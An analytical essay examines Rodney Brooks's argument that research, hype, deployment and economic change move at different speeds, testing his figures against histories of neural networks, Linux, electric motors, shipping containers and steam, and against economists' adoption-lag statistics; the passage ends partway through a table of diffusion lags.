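# Rodney Brooks's four time scales of technology development and deployment

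## What Brooks argued and how he came to it

Rodney Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* is an essay of about 1,300 words on why people misjudge when new technologies will arrive. Brooks, a roboticist, published it on his blog on 1 August 2026. He argues that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at four different speeds. People who apply the speed of one to another make predictions that are, he writes, "outrageously wrong, and sometimes damaging". His main targets are the current promises that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained neural networks behind today's chatbots, will replace office workers and that humanoid robots will replace manual workers.

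Brooks earned his first degrees at Flinders University in South Australia, completed a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981, and joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. He directed MIT's AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, then its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

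He has also spent decades trying to sell robots, with mixed results. iRobot, which he started in 1990 with two of his students, released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and had sold 25 million robots by 2019 (MIT Technology Review, *Rodney Brooks*, 2019). Brooks left in 2008, and a *Fortune* article later described the company as bankrupt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Rethink Robotics, which he co-founded in 2008, made factory robots that could safely work beside people. It found too few buyers and sold its technology in 2018. In a Deccan Herald profile, industry observers blame safety mechanics that made the robots less precise, while Brooks thinks the design was too unlike what robot buyers were used to.

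Brooks's current company, Robust.AI, dates from 2019. Winn (2026), in *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*, describes its robot, Carter, which resembles a utility cart on wheels and moves goods around warehouses and factories alongside human staff. Brooks has deployed robots himself, but he also sells them, and a warehouse manager who expects capable humanoids within two years has a reason to put off buying carts. Six days before the essay appeared, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, wrote that his company's robots "just work" and contrasted them with the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's driverless-car business, which need help from several crews of people.

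### The four scales

Brooks numbers his scales from one to four. The table lists each scale's name, its start and end points, and the time he allows for it.

| Scale | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time Brooks allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research scale | A new research idea | A really solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| 2. Hype scale | Almost nobody has heard of the idea | Business papers mention it daily; later it fades | No figure; about a year in his example |
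| 3. Deployment scale | A solidly engineered product | Mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| 4. Economy scale | Deployment at scale | A reshaped world economy | More than 50 years |

Brooks argues that research is slow because researchers make many false starts and because a field sometimes has to wait decades for someone to get past one hard step. He gives the example of neural networks, which took sixty years by his count. But research can feel fast once an idea works solidly in the laboratory. Often there is then what he calls a gold rush phase, when researchers bring out a major variation on the idea about twice a year and "it feels like the ground is shaking under us".

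Brooks would expect a better AI model every few months during the gold rush phase that follows a laboratory success, so a run of such models neither refutes nor confirms his argument. A fundamentally new idea going from conception to solid demonstration in much less than ten years would count against it, as would a product working its way into most businesses in much less than twenty.

Hype needs no supply chain, and Brooks says it moves fast because researchers and companies relabel what they were already doing and claim to have been doing it all along. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements on San Francisco's buses for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. A year later he had trouble finding a bus with an AI advertisement for anything else. Each object of hype fades when a new one comes along. Brooks thinks outsiders confuse this publicity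 with the research it draws on, and believe the claims about how soon everything will change.

Brooks argues that deployment is slow even for software, the case least favourable to his argument. Copying software costs nothing, and if the machines already exist, going from one copy to thousands takes few materials. He still puts adoption at twenty years or more, because some firms wait to see how the software works out for others and some do not want to change the way they do business. He gives the open-source operating system Linux as an example. Makers of hardware also have to build supply chains and customer support, and Brooks reckons that getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He was telling students much the same years ago. Aaron Edsinger, who worked on humanoid robots under him, recalls in the Deccan Herald profile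 asking for advice on starting a company. Brooks told him to picture shipping a robot as a sheet of graph paper with one square coloured in for his dissertation.

The economy scale is the longest of the four and the one Brooks explains least. He names domesticated animals, sailing ships, domestic electrification, commercial air travel and container shipping, and says that each took over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale to reshape the world's economy. He calls this "essentially a human lifetime" and adds in brackets that the correlation is causal, but does not explain how. Perhaps he means that people who learned the old way of working have to retire before the new way takes over. A reader who had managed federal research programmes suggested a similar mechanism in the comments, in which graduate students become leaders of their fields about twenty years after their doctorates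 and the ideas they worked on when young become popular again.

A made-up case shows how mixing up the time scales produces a wrong date. Suppose a bookkeeping program for companies works convincingly in a laboratory in 2026 and a better version follows every six months. A forecaster who applies that pace to adoption might expect most companies to be using the program by 2028, four versions later, and the economy to look different by 2030. By Brooks's figures, even if the program were already a finished product, mass adoption would come in 2046 at the earliest and a reshaped economy after 2076. The forecaster could be right about the pace of improvement and still predict mass adoption at least eighteen years too early.

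### Gaps in the definitions

Brooks's research scale ends with a solid laboratory demonstration, and his deployment scale begins with a solidly engineered product. Neither scale covers the work of turning the demonstration into the product, which can take years. He also gives no test for when a product counts as solidly engineered. Brooks first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. If that car was the product, deployment had been under way for fourteen years when he wrote. If the product came later, the count is shorter. This makes the scheme hard to test, because a defender can choose a start date that fits it, saying that a technology that spread quickly had been ready for longer than people thought and that one that spread slowly was ready all along.

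Another reader, commenting on firms buying automation for the first time, would separate a successful demonstration, repeatable operation on the intended task, and a rollout to other production lines or sites. An outsider can check for repeatable operation, so it would be a better starting point for measuring time than Brooks's phrase.

"Mass adoption" is just as loosely defined. It could cover both a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around one, though the second would take decades longer if Brooks is right. He presumably means the second kind when he says adoption takes twenty years, because he attributes the delay to firms that hesitate to "re-engineer their business" around new software. A high count of users would therefore not be enough to show that mass adoption had happened.

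The same goes for reshaping an economy. Brooks's list includes both container shipping and the domestication of animals, and a standard low enough to include container shipping is much easier to meet than one set by farming with animals. It is also unclear whether the fifty years include the twenty. A product that is ready in 2026 could reshape the economy by about 2076 if the fifty years start with the first deployments, or nearer 2096 if they start only once adoption is massive. Brooks's wording, "continuous at scale deployment", fits the later date better.

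Brooks also makes stronger claims for some time scales than for others. He says software "typically" takes twenty years, which allows for exceptions. He presents fifty years as a general rule that holds for all his economic examples, so a single well-documented exception would weaken that claim more. He cites no statistics for either claim. The essay relies on examples he chose, several from his own working life.

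### Earlier versions of the argument

Brooks has long cautioned people about AI hype. In 2025 he reposted *AI: great expectations*, a column he had written for a manufacturing trade magazine in March 1988. In 2017 he published an essay on seven ways of thinking that lead to mistaken predictions about robots and AI. In a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he discussed forecasts that more than 90 per cent of certain physical jobs would disappear. He asked how many robots were then working in one of those jobs and how many realistic demonstrations anyone had given. The answer to both was zero. He was already counting demonstrations separately from working robots, though he had not yet estimated how many years separate the two.

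In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (April 2025), Brooks told the story of robot map-making, or SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), to argue for steady public funding of research. He presented a paper on the subject at a robotics conference in St Louis in March 1985, as did Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond from Toulouse. The two sides had independently invented the same technique, called loop closing. As a robot moves around, recording where it is relative to the obstacles around it, its estimate of its own position slowly drifts. When it recognises a place where it has been before, the difference between its estimated position and its actual one shows how far it has drifted, and the robot can correct all the estimates it made between the two visits.

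Neither paper was much use in practice. The Toulouse pair had run experiments using sonar, but Brooks considers their geometry quite bad. He had used vision and run no experiments, and he calls his own geometry far worse. In 1986 Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman published a better way of handling the uncertainty, which Brooks says made the idea "practical-ish". Hundreds of people worked on it over the next twenty years. Early this century a simple form of lidar, which measures distance by laser, more or less worked for map-making, but cameras still did not. Cameras became practical after demand from deep learning led manufacturers to produce cheap graphics processors in quantity. In a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) counted SLAM, which Robust.AI depends on, as mature.

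The story gives some support to the later essay, but it does not line up well with the scales. The thirty years that Brooks counts run from an idea to the start of practical use, so they cover the research scale and the unassigned engineering after it. They are little evidence for the twenty years he allows for adoption. The ending is also a reason not to treat any of the durations as fixed. Camera-based mapping became practical when it did because a different industry had made processors cheap. In the September talk Brooks added that smartphones had brought down the price of cameras and motion sensors for robots, and that electric scooters had done the same for motors and batteries. These examples suggest that a boom in one technology can shorten the wait for another.

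One of Brooks's own ideas went from conception to laboratory demonstration in about five years, half the minimum in his essay. According to MIT Technology Review, he was staying with his in-laws in Thailand in December 1984 when he watched insects and wondered how such small brains managed what his robots could not. Back in Massachusetts, he dropped the heavy mathematics and built robots that followed a few simple rules, such as not hitting things. By 1990 he had enough working robots to use as evidence in a well-known paper, "Elephants Don't Play Chess". The Roomba took another twelve years.

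Brooks (2026) described all four speeds together in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his yearly review of forecasts he first made in 2018. He wrote that his predictions had really been about the speeds of research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the world's economy. He called these speeds "very different and driven by very different realities", and he described the mistake of jumping between them much as he would in August. He attributed his sense of the speeds to watching AI and robotics professionally for 42 years up to 2018. The passage gives no durations; he added those in the August essay.

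The scorecard also covers SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks calculated that this was growth of 38 per cent a year for eight years, a very high rate for any complex technology, and admitted that he had not foreseen it. He also cited the German V-2, a weapon developed in the early 1940s, of which 3,172 were launched at targets in the last eight months of the war. So he knows of hardware that scaled fast, at least when a government at war or a company that is its own biggest customer was pushing it. The August essay mentions neither rocket.

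On 8 November 2026, in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks repeated that all new technologies take decades of sustained effort to become practical. He remained sceptical about dates, but he granted that machine learning is having "tremendous success after success" and said that nobody knows how far current methods can go.

### The reply to "this time is different"

In a comment on the August essay, one reader agreed that cycles are longer than people expect but objected that they may be getting shorter. The car took fifty years to become commonplace, the reader said, and generative AI might take ten.

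Brooks almost certainly wrote the answer himself, since it refers to "my whole point about this blog post" and "all the examples I used". He told the reader that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone involved in his examples had also made. In his view, the only reason to think the present is special is the wish to be living at a special moment, which he compared to expecting the return of Jesus.

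Brooks has a fair inductive point. If people in each earlier wave of excitement wrongly believed that theirs would be the exception, then feeling that way now is poor evidence that this wave is different. But the reader had asked whether the cycles are getting shorter. A gradual shortening, from fifty years for the car to perhaps ten for generative AI, could be the continuation of a trend rather than a break with history. Brooks's reply explains why people might want to believe that the cycles are shrinking, but he did not offer the dates and adoption figures needed to show whether they are.

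Apart from that exchange, the essay seems to have drawn little response. Another commenter went further than Brooks and thought the hype could die within a couple of months and take LLMs with it. Brooks's September 2025 essay against humanoid robots drew a much stronger response. At least a dozen people asked the AI researcher Chris Paxton whether he agreed with it, the Deccan Herald reported, and Paxton disagreed.

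## The historical cases behind the four time scales

Most of the dates in Brooks's essay are right. The intervals he draws from them are less reliable, because nearly every case has several reasonable start and end dates, and the choice can change the length by decades. Steam and neural networks give his argument some support. Linux fits his twenty years only if Microsoft is used as the end point, and shipping containers, which he lists among the fifty-year cases, spread much faster than that.

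### Neural networks from 1943 to LLMs

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a simple switch that adds up incoming signals and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They showed that networks of these switches could carry out logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". The networks could not learn, though, so a person had to choose every connection.

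By 1960 Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff, at Stanford, had a unit that adjusted itself. Each input has a weight, and the unit multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. After each attempt it changes every weight by a small fraction of the error times that weight's input:

change in weight = learning rate × (right answer − output) × input

Suppose two inputs both equal 1 and have weights of 0.2 and 0.3, so the output is 0.5. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each weight goes up by 0.05. The next output is 0.6, and repeating the adjustment brings it close to 1. Brooks dates the standard artificial neuron to this work, although Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated a learning network, the perceptron, in 1958.

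This rule needs a known right answer for every unit, and only the output units have one. A single layer of units can't learn even "one or the other but not both". Extra layers between the input and output would solve that, but in 1960 nobody had a good way to train them.

In 1979, Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, designed a network that could recognise a shape anywhere in a picture. It did this by repeating the same small feature detector at every position in the image. Engineers now call this design a convolutional network, though Fukushima did not train his the way people train such networks today.

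That method, backpropagation, became well known in 1986 through a paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed, so that units in the middle can learn too. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs combined convolution and backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes, and by the late 1990s a successor to their system was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

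In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a much larger convolutional network in a contest to label photographs. The network's five best guesses omitted the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Computer-vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

The 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", by eight researchers mostly at Google, introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once and calculate how much each should affect the interpretation of the others. This suits graphics processors, which do many small calculations at the same time. Developers then created LLMs by training ever larger transformers to predict the next word in huge collections of text.

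### What the sixty years measure

Brooks says neural networks spent sixty years "in the research making". Counting from Widrow in 1960 to ChatGPT in late 2022 gives 62 years. Counting from McCulloch and Pitts gives 79, close to the "80 year history" of learning methods in his November essay. He was less definite in 2018, when his *Steps Toward Super Intelligence* listed five approximate start dates for neural networks (1954, 1960, 1969, 1986 and 2006) followed by an ellipsis. The blog post *Rodney Brooks on AI and robotics* (2020) reproduces this list. The success of 2012 came 58 years after the first date and six years after the last.

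The cause of the delay matters more for forecasting. From 1989 on, the field mostly needed faster computers and more data. LeCun's best-known network of the 1990s had about 60,000 adjustable weights and learned from 60,000 small images of digits. The 2012 network had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs. It used some newer techniques that made deep networks easier to train, but its basic method was much the same as LeCun's.

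He could not have followed it at that size in 1989. Training the 2012 network took very roughly 500,000 trillion arithmetic operations, which two graphics cards made for video games completed in under a week. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest computers on sale in 1989, could perform at most about 2.7 billion operations a second, so it would have needed about six years, running nothing else. The labelled photographs did not exist either. Researchers collected them from the web in the late 2000s and paid people online to label them.

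The earlier decades are harder to interpret. Between 1960 and 1986 the field lacked a widely known way to train middle layers, which seems like a missing idea, but Linnainmaa's calculation was in print for sixteen of those years, and money and fashion were part of the trouble. Seymour Papert, who wrote a well-known 1969 critique of perceptrons with Marvin Minsky, later told the story as a fable about two sisters. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, the "artificial" sister, who builds models of the mind out of computer programs, wants the US Defense Department's research money to herself, and Minsky and Papert set out to kill her "natural" sister, who builds neural networks. Public money later helped neural networks too. Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI’s rise* (2024) credits federal funding for cognitive research with laying the groundwork for today's AI.

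In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the design of computers had strongly influenced researchers' models of thought and had led AI in particular directions. If so, hardware held neural networks back both by being too slow to run large ones and by making other approaches seem more natural.

If the sixty years were mainly thinking time, another idea of the same size might take decades however many data centres companies build. The next idea could be quicker if they were mainly a wait for computers, because the computers it needs may already be running. The transformer is some evidence that the wait was mainly for computers. Three years after the transformer paper, OpenAI had GPT-3, a transformer that could write passable essays and simple computer code, and after five and a half years it had ChatGPT. Even counting from 2014, when other researchers first used attention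 for machine translation, GPT-3 took only six years.

Brooks can fairly answer that the transformer was one of the tweaks he expects in a gold rush phase, and that the underlying idea was still the neural network. But this makes the research scale less useful to a forecaster, because some of the most important advances are then tweaks, which can arrive quickly. One of his own forecasts supports this point. On 1 January 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would come no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already written the key paper for it. The transformer paper had appeared in June 2017, as Brooks notes in his 2026 scorecard. His forecast was good, and it allowed for less than six years between the key paper and the next big thing.

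Neural networks show that a fruitful idea can take decades to succeed, but they are weaker evidence that the next one must. An idea that needs only today's chips and data might advance as fast as the transformer did, while one that needs something nobody makes yet, such as a good artificial hand, could take as long as neural networks did.

### Unix, Linux and the choice of finish line

Brooks's software case begins in 1969, when researchers at Bell Labs started work on the Unix operating system. Commercial versions were shipping fifteen years later, he writes, "but the dominant operating system was Microsoft Windows". Linux followed in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012.

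Brooks puts Windows too early. Fifteen years after 1969 is 1984, but the first version of Windows went on sale in November 1985, and Windows became popular with version 3.0 in 1990. The dominant system on personal computers in 1984 was Microsoft's text-only MS-DOS. Commercial Unix also came earlier than he suggests. Microsoft, one of the companies that sold it, announced its version, Xenix, in 1980.

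Unix's slow start also had a legal cause. Bell Labs belonged to the telephone company AT&T, which had promised the US government in 1956 to stay out of most businesses other than telephones. AT&T could license Unix but could not sell it as an ordinary product until its monopoly was broken up in 1984. That delay had little to do with customers' caution, which is Brooks's explanation for software's slowness.

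Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote Linux as a new core for an operating system that behaved like Unix, so it was not a continuation of the same product either. Whether to count from 1969 or 1991 is therefore debatable, and Brooks's choice of 2012 as the end date is odder still. Microsoft began letting customers run Linux on its cloud computing service that year. Microsoft was Linux's main commercial rival, and its chief executive had called Linux a cancer in 2001, so Brooks is measuring Linux's spread by when one of its most reluctant adopters accepted it.

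| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs begins Unix, 1969 | Microsoft's cloud service accepts Linux, 2012 | 43 |
| Torvalds releases Linux, 1991 | Microsoft's cloud service accepts Linux, 2012 | 21 |
| Linux version 1.0, 1994 | Microsoft's cloud service accepts Linux, 2012 | 18 |
| Linux version 1.0, 1994 | Linux runs most of the 500 fastest supercomputers, by 2005 | 11 at most |
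| Linux version 1.0, 1994 | IBM says it will spend a billion dollars on Linux in a year, 2000 | 6 |
| Linux version 1.0, 1994 | Linux becomes the usual system on office computers | Has not happened |

Brooks's definition of the deployment scale starts with a solidly engineered product, so 1994 is probably the fairest starting point. IBM's announcement came too early to count as mass adoption, and supercomputers are a specialised market. For servers, ten to twenty years seems a reasonable estimate. That is slower than enthusiasts for new software tend to expect and a little faster than Brooks's figure.

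Windows, which Brooks mentions only as the rival, spread faster. In 1999 a US judge found that Microsoft had held more than 90 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers throughout the decade. During that decade Microsoft moved most of those users from MS-DOS to Windows. Windows became dominant less than ten years after version 3.0, largely because computer makers installed it before selling their machines, so most buyers never had to decide to adopt it. When software comes with something people already buy, it can evidently spread without much of the hesitation that Brooks describes.

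### Why factories took decades to gain from electric motors

The classic study of slow economic change is "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the Stanford economic historian Paul David. David wanted to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He thought the same thing had happened with electricity a century before.

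A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working, and machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, regardless of the order of the work. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and the buildings had to be strong enough to support the shafts.

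At first, factory owners who bought electric motors mostly used them in place of the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came from putting a small motor on each machine. The owner could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch them off one at a time, and build a cheaper single-storey building with better light. This design took decades to become standard, though it is obvious in hindsight, as Newport points out in *On the Dynamo and Email*.

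Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the change to electric drive between 1880 and 1930. He found that electric drive cut the energy machinery needed and, more importantly, raised output from the same capital and labour. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of US manufacturing in the 1920s, and David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the overall acceleration.

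David's explanation for the delay is mostly economic. Factories with shafts and belts still made money, and scrapping a sound building for a better layout did not pay. Electric drive therefore spread fastest in new industries and new plants. Electricity also had to get cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design for it. David later generalised this to other technologies that spread through the whole economy (*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, 2000). Such technologies need new plant, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits, and putting these in place typically takes "decades, rather than years".

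David called himself a cautious optimist about computers and expected productivity growth to recover. He warned that enthusiasts can see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles just in front of them, which he called "technological presbyopia". He also warned against the opposite error of deciding that a technology was never any good because its gains are late. He denied that the gains come automatically, since firms can spend years and a lot of money on approaches that fail. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright also rejected a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge and compared American electrification with Britain's. If the surge depended on local conditions, the technology alone cannot determine how many years the gains take.

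This history supports Brooks's general point better than his number. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, and the factory gains arrived about forty years later, in the 1920s. But Brooks means to count from when deployment is already at scale. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories, so counting from the start of large-scale use gives only twenty to thirty years.

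Brooks's essay names domestic electrification, which was slower in some places. According to David, about 3 per cent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century. The newsletter *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* is also relevant to this figure. By 1930 about two-thirds of homes had electricity, and by 1950 more than nine in ten did, after the government had helped pay for lines to farms. Electricity took about fifty years to reach almost everyone, but it had changed manufacturing long before that.

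### Shipping containers

Containers are the best test of the fifty-year claim because Brooks chose the case himself and economists have measured it. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) dates the first voyage to 26 April 1956, when a converted tanker, the Ideal-X, left Newark for Houston with 58 containers. Its owner, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean, wanted to move goods from door to door without unpacking them. In 1959 the first purpose-built container crane could handle 400 tons an hour, more than forty times what a gang of dockers averaged.

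For ten years container shipping was an American business. Shipping lines used boxes of different sizes, and international standards for size, strength and lifting came only in 1964 and 1965. International services began in 1966. The share of Britain's suitable trade that travelled in containers then rose quickly, from 20 per cent in 1967 to about 80 per cent in 1973. Japan began in 1969 and passed 80 per cent in the late 1970s. Of the 157 countries in the study, 122 had begun to handle containers by 1983, and the other 35 had still not done so by 1990.

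Work at the docks changed just as fast. Between 1965 and 1970–71, the cargo a British or European dock worker handled rose from 1.7 to 30 tons an hour. Insurance on goods shipped between Europe and Australia fell from 24 pence a ton to 4 because the cargo was harder to steal, and the journey time fell from 70 days to 34.

Bernhofen and colleagues estimated the effect of containers on trade by comparing pairs of countries that both had container facilities with pairs where at least one did not, at intervals of about five years from 1962 to 1990. They covered roughly 500 kinds of product and allowed for trade agreements and for other changes within each country. Among 22 industrialised countries, containers were associated with increases in the natural logarithm of trade of 0.987 in the first five years, 0.842 in the next five and 0.766 in the five after that. These add up to 2.595, so trade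 after fifteen years was about 13.4 times (e^2.595) what it would otherwise have been, a rise of 1,240 per cent.

That number is too large to read as the effect on total world trade, which grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990 from all causes. The estimate is an average over flows of single products between two countries. Most of these flows were tiny, and a trade in cutlery that grew from almost nothing counts as much as a huge trade in machinery. Countries may also have built container ports because they already expected more trade. Bernhofen and colleagues tested for this by checking whether trade was already growing faster before the containers came. They found no such growth in their main comparison of industrialised countries, but they did find it in some of their other comparisons and in the sample of all countries, so they attribute the extra trade to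 containers "only with caution".

They trust a second comparison more, which uses a list German engineers made in 1968 of the goods that would fit in a container. Between industrialised countries that both used containers, trade in those goods grew 17.4 per cent more than trade in other goods, and all of the extra growth came within the first five years. This probably understates the effect, since new ports and rail terminals helped other goods as well. The true effect could be almost anywhere between the two estimates, but both show a large change in trade within five years of adoption.

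There is also evidence against containers having a big effect. Another economist, David Hummels, found that ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984, when containers should have been making shipping cheaper. Fuel had become expensive. Bernhofen and colleagues reply that most of the saving was on land and in port. Before containers, the sea crossing made up 24 per cent of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, and port charges made up 49 per cent.

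Under Brooks's rule, containers should have taken at least fifty years to reshape the world economy, which means until about 2006 counting from the Ideal-X, or 2016 counting from the first international services. By 1983 they had spread to most of the world's trading countries, and geographers who studied the industry described it as mature. Brooks could argue that the real reshaping came with the global supply chains of the 1990s and 2000s, which also needed cheap computing and new methods of managing stock. That would fit the fifty-year figure, but only by dating the change from its last large consequence. People in a port city whose docks had closed by 1975 would have had good reason to think the change had already happened.

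### Aircraft and steam

Commercial aviation can support the case for either slow or fast deployment. The first scheduled passenger flights on an aeroplane took place in Florida in 1914, and Bernhofen and colleagues put the dramatic fall in the cost of air transport in the early 1990s, more than 75 years later. But aeroplanes overtook ships much sooner on the Atlantic route, where the two competed directly. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane in 1939, and by 1958 more people were crossing by air than by sea, despite a world war in between.

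Steam is a much better case for Brooks, who describes it at length in his November 2026 essay. People first used steam power at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. Fifty-seven years later, James Watt's separate condenser, which saved much fuel by cooling the steam outside the main cylinder, made steam engines efficient enough for wide use in factories. Around 1838, steamships could carry enough coal to cross an ocean and still make a profit on cargo. The steam turbine followed in 1884 and made large-scale electricity generation possible. But cars came to use other power sources, and steam was no use for aeroplanes. Brooks dates the end of its new successes to about 1900.

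The economic statistics are consistent with a long delay. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its main effect after 1850, about eighty years after Watt's patent.

Brooks draws two lessons from steam, phrased as a koan: "Things work until they don't" and "Things don't work until they do". The first means that a technology can take over one field after another for generations and then stop, without anyone knowing beforehand where. He applies this to neural networks and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and concludes that researchers should be working on successors to both now. This is sensible advice for anyone who funds research, but it is no use as a forecast because it doesn't say when either technology will stop advancing,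 which took nearly two centuries for steam.

The second lesson is Brooks's familiar claim that all new technologies take decades to become practical. Reinforcement learning is a fair example. According to a list of historical papers on his *Rodney Brooks Bio* page, the term comes from a 1963 paper by Donald Michie on a machine, built from matchboxes, that learned to play noughts and crosses. Fifty-three years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol using reinforcement learning along with other methods. But "all" is hard to defend. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and doctors were using them to look at broken bones early the next year.

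### How the choice of cases affects the answer

A defender of the fifty-year rule could reconcile it with Röntgen's case by counting from the development of the glass discharge tubes he used, which physicists had been improving for decades. The same argument could be made for containers, since American, British and French railways had tried out sealed boxes before the Second World War. Testing the fifty-year figure properly would require first fixing the rules for when to start and stop counting, then applying them to every technology of a certain kind, including the unremarkable ones.

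Brooks picked technologies that he already knew had changed the world and that illustrate how long it took. His list can't show what is typical, because it leaves out fast successes, such as X-rays, and most of the ideas that went nowhere. Adding the fast successes would shorten the average wait, while adding the failures would lower the estimated chance that a new idea succeeds, which is closer to Brooks's warning about hype.

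Hindsight also affects when we say a technology's development began. It is now clear that McCulloch and Pitts began something in 1943, but in 1970 a sensible person might have thought they had not. Dean (2026), in *Science on Screen*, argues that the intellectual foundations of AI were in place well before the film *2001* came out in 1968, and asks why voice assistants and self-driving cars then took so long. Forecasters today have the same difficulty looking forward. The literature may already contain an idea that is forty years into a sixty-year development, and it will seem to have come from nowhere when it succeeds.

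The history of containers also contradicts Brooks's claim that everyone involved in his examples thought their time was different. Many transport experts of the 1950s and 1960s made the opposite mistake. They judged containers a niche technology and assumed in many studies that trade would follow existing trends, with the same cargo gradually moving into boxes. The Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that containers would help New York's factories and not affect its clothing industry. He did not foresee that cheap shipping could move much of American manufacturing elsewhere.

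Individual histories can show why some technologies took longer to deploy than others. Electric motors spread slowly and containers quickly, though both required people to rebuild their workplaces. Each factory owner had to decide separately whether to rebuild a factory that was still profitable, while a fairly small number of shipping lines, railways and port authorities could move much of a country's trade into containers. These organizations had an agreed standard to build to, and ports that delayed lost business to those that adopted containers. The US military also sped up adoption. By 1970, half of its cargo on critical routes to Vietnam was travelling in containers, and McLean's ships had empty containers to fill on the way home.

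## Statistics on how long technologies take to spread

Economists have estimated how long dozens of technologies took to arrive in more than a hundred countries, which reduces some of the bias of hand-picked cases. The average delay is over forty years, and it has been getting shorter for two centuries, a trend Brooks does not discuss in his essay. These averages can't be used to test his twenty-year figure for software directly, because they measure the time from a technology's invention to the start of real use in each country, while his deployment scale measures the time from a finished product to mass adoption.

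### How economists estimate an adoption lag

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, an interval called the adoption lag.

Nobody wrote down the year in which Argentina adopted the steamship, so the start dates have to come from later statistics, such as shipping tonnage or the number of computers. In the working version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) explain how they did this. They treat a technology as a series of improved versions. A second version adds a lot to what a country can do with the first, while a forty-first adds little to the previous forty. Use therefore climbs steeply at first and then settles towards a steady rate of growth. Leaving out the terms for national income, the equation is roughly

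log of use = level + a × t + b × ln(t − T)

where t is the current year and T is the year adoption began. Five years after adoption, one more year raises the last logarithm by ln(6/5), or 0.18. After fifty years it adds only ln(51/50), or 0.02. A country whose growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have started recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated a and b from American data, assumed they were the same everywhere, and then found the level and start date that best fitted each other country.

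For steam and motor ships, this gives start dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The lags after the first American steamboat patent, in 1788, range from 25 to 171 years.

Some of the estimates are odd, such as one implying that the United States adopted passenger railways in 1882, although American trains had carried passengers since 1830. About a third of the estimates were unusable, mostly because they dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention. The 836 usable estimates in the working version have a mean lag of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any single technology. Differences between technologies account for 54 per cent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 per cent.

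The working version also gives the American lag for each technology as a difference from the average.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag, all countries (years) | US lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 35 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 26 |
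| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

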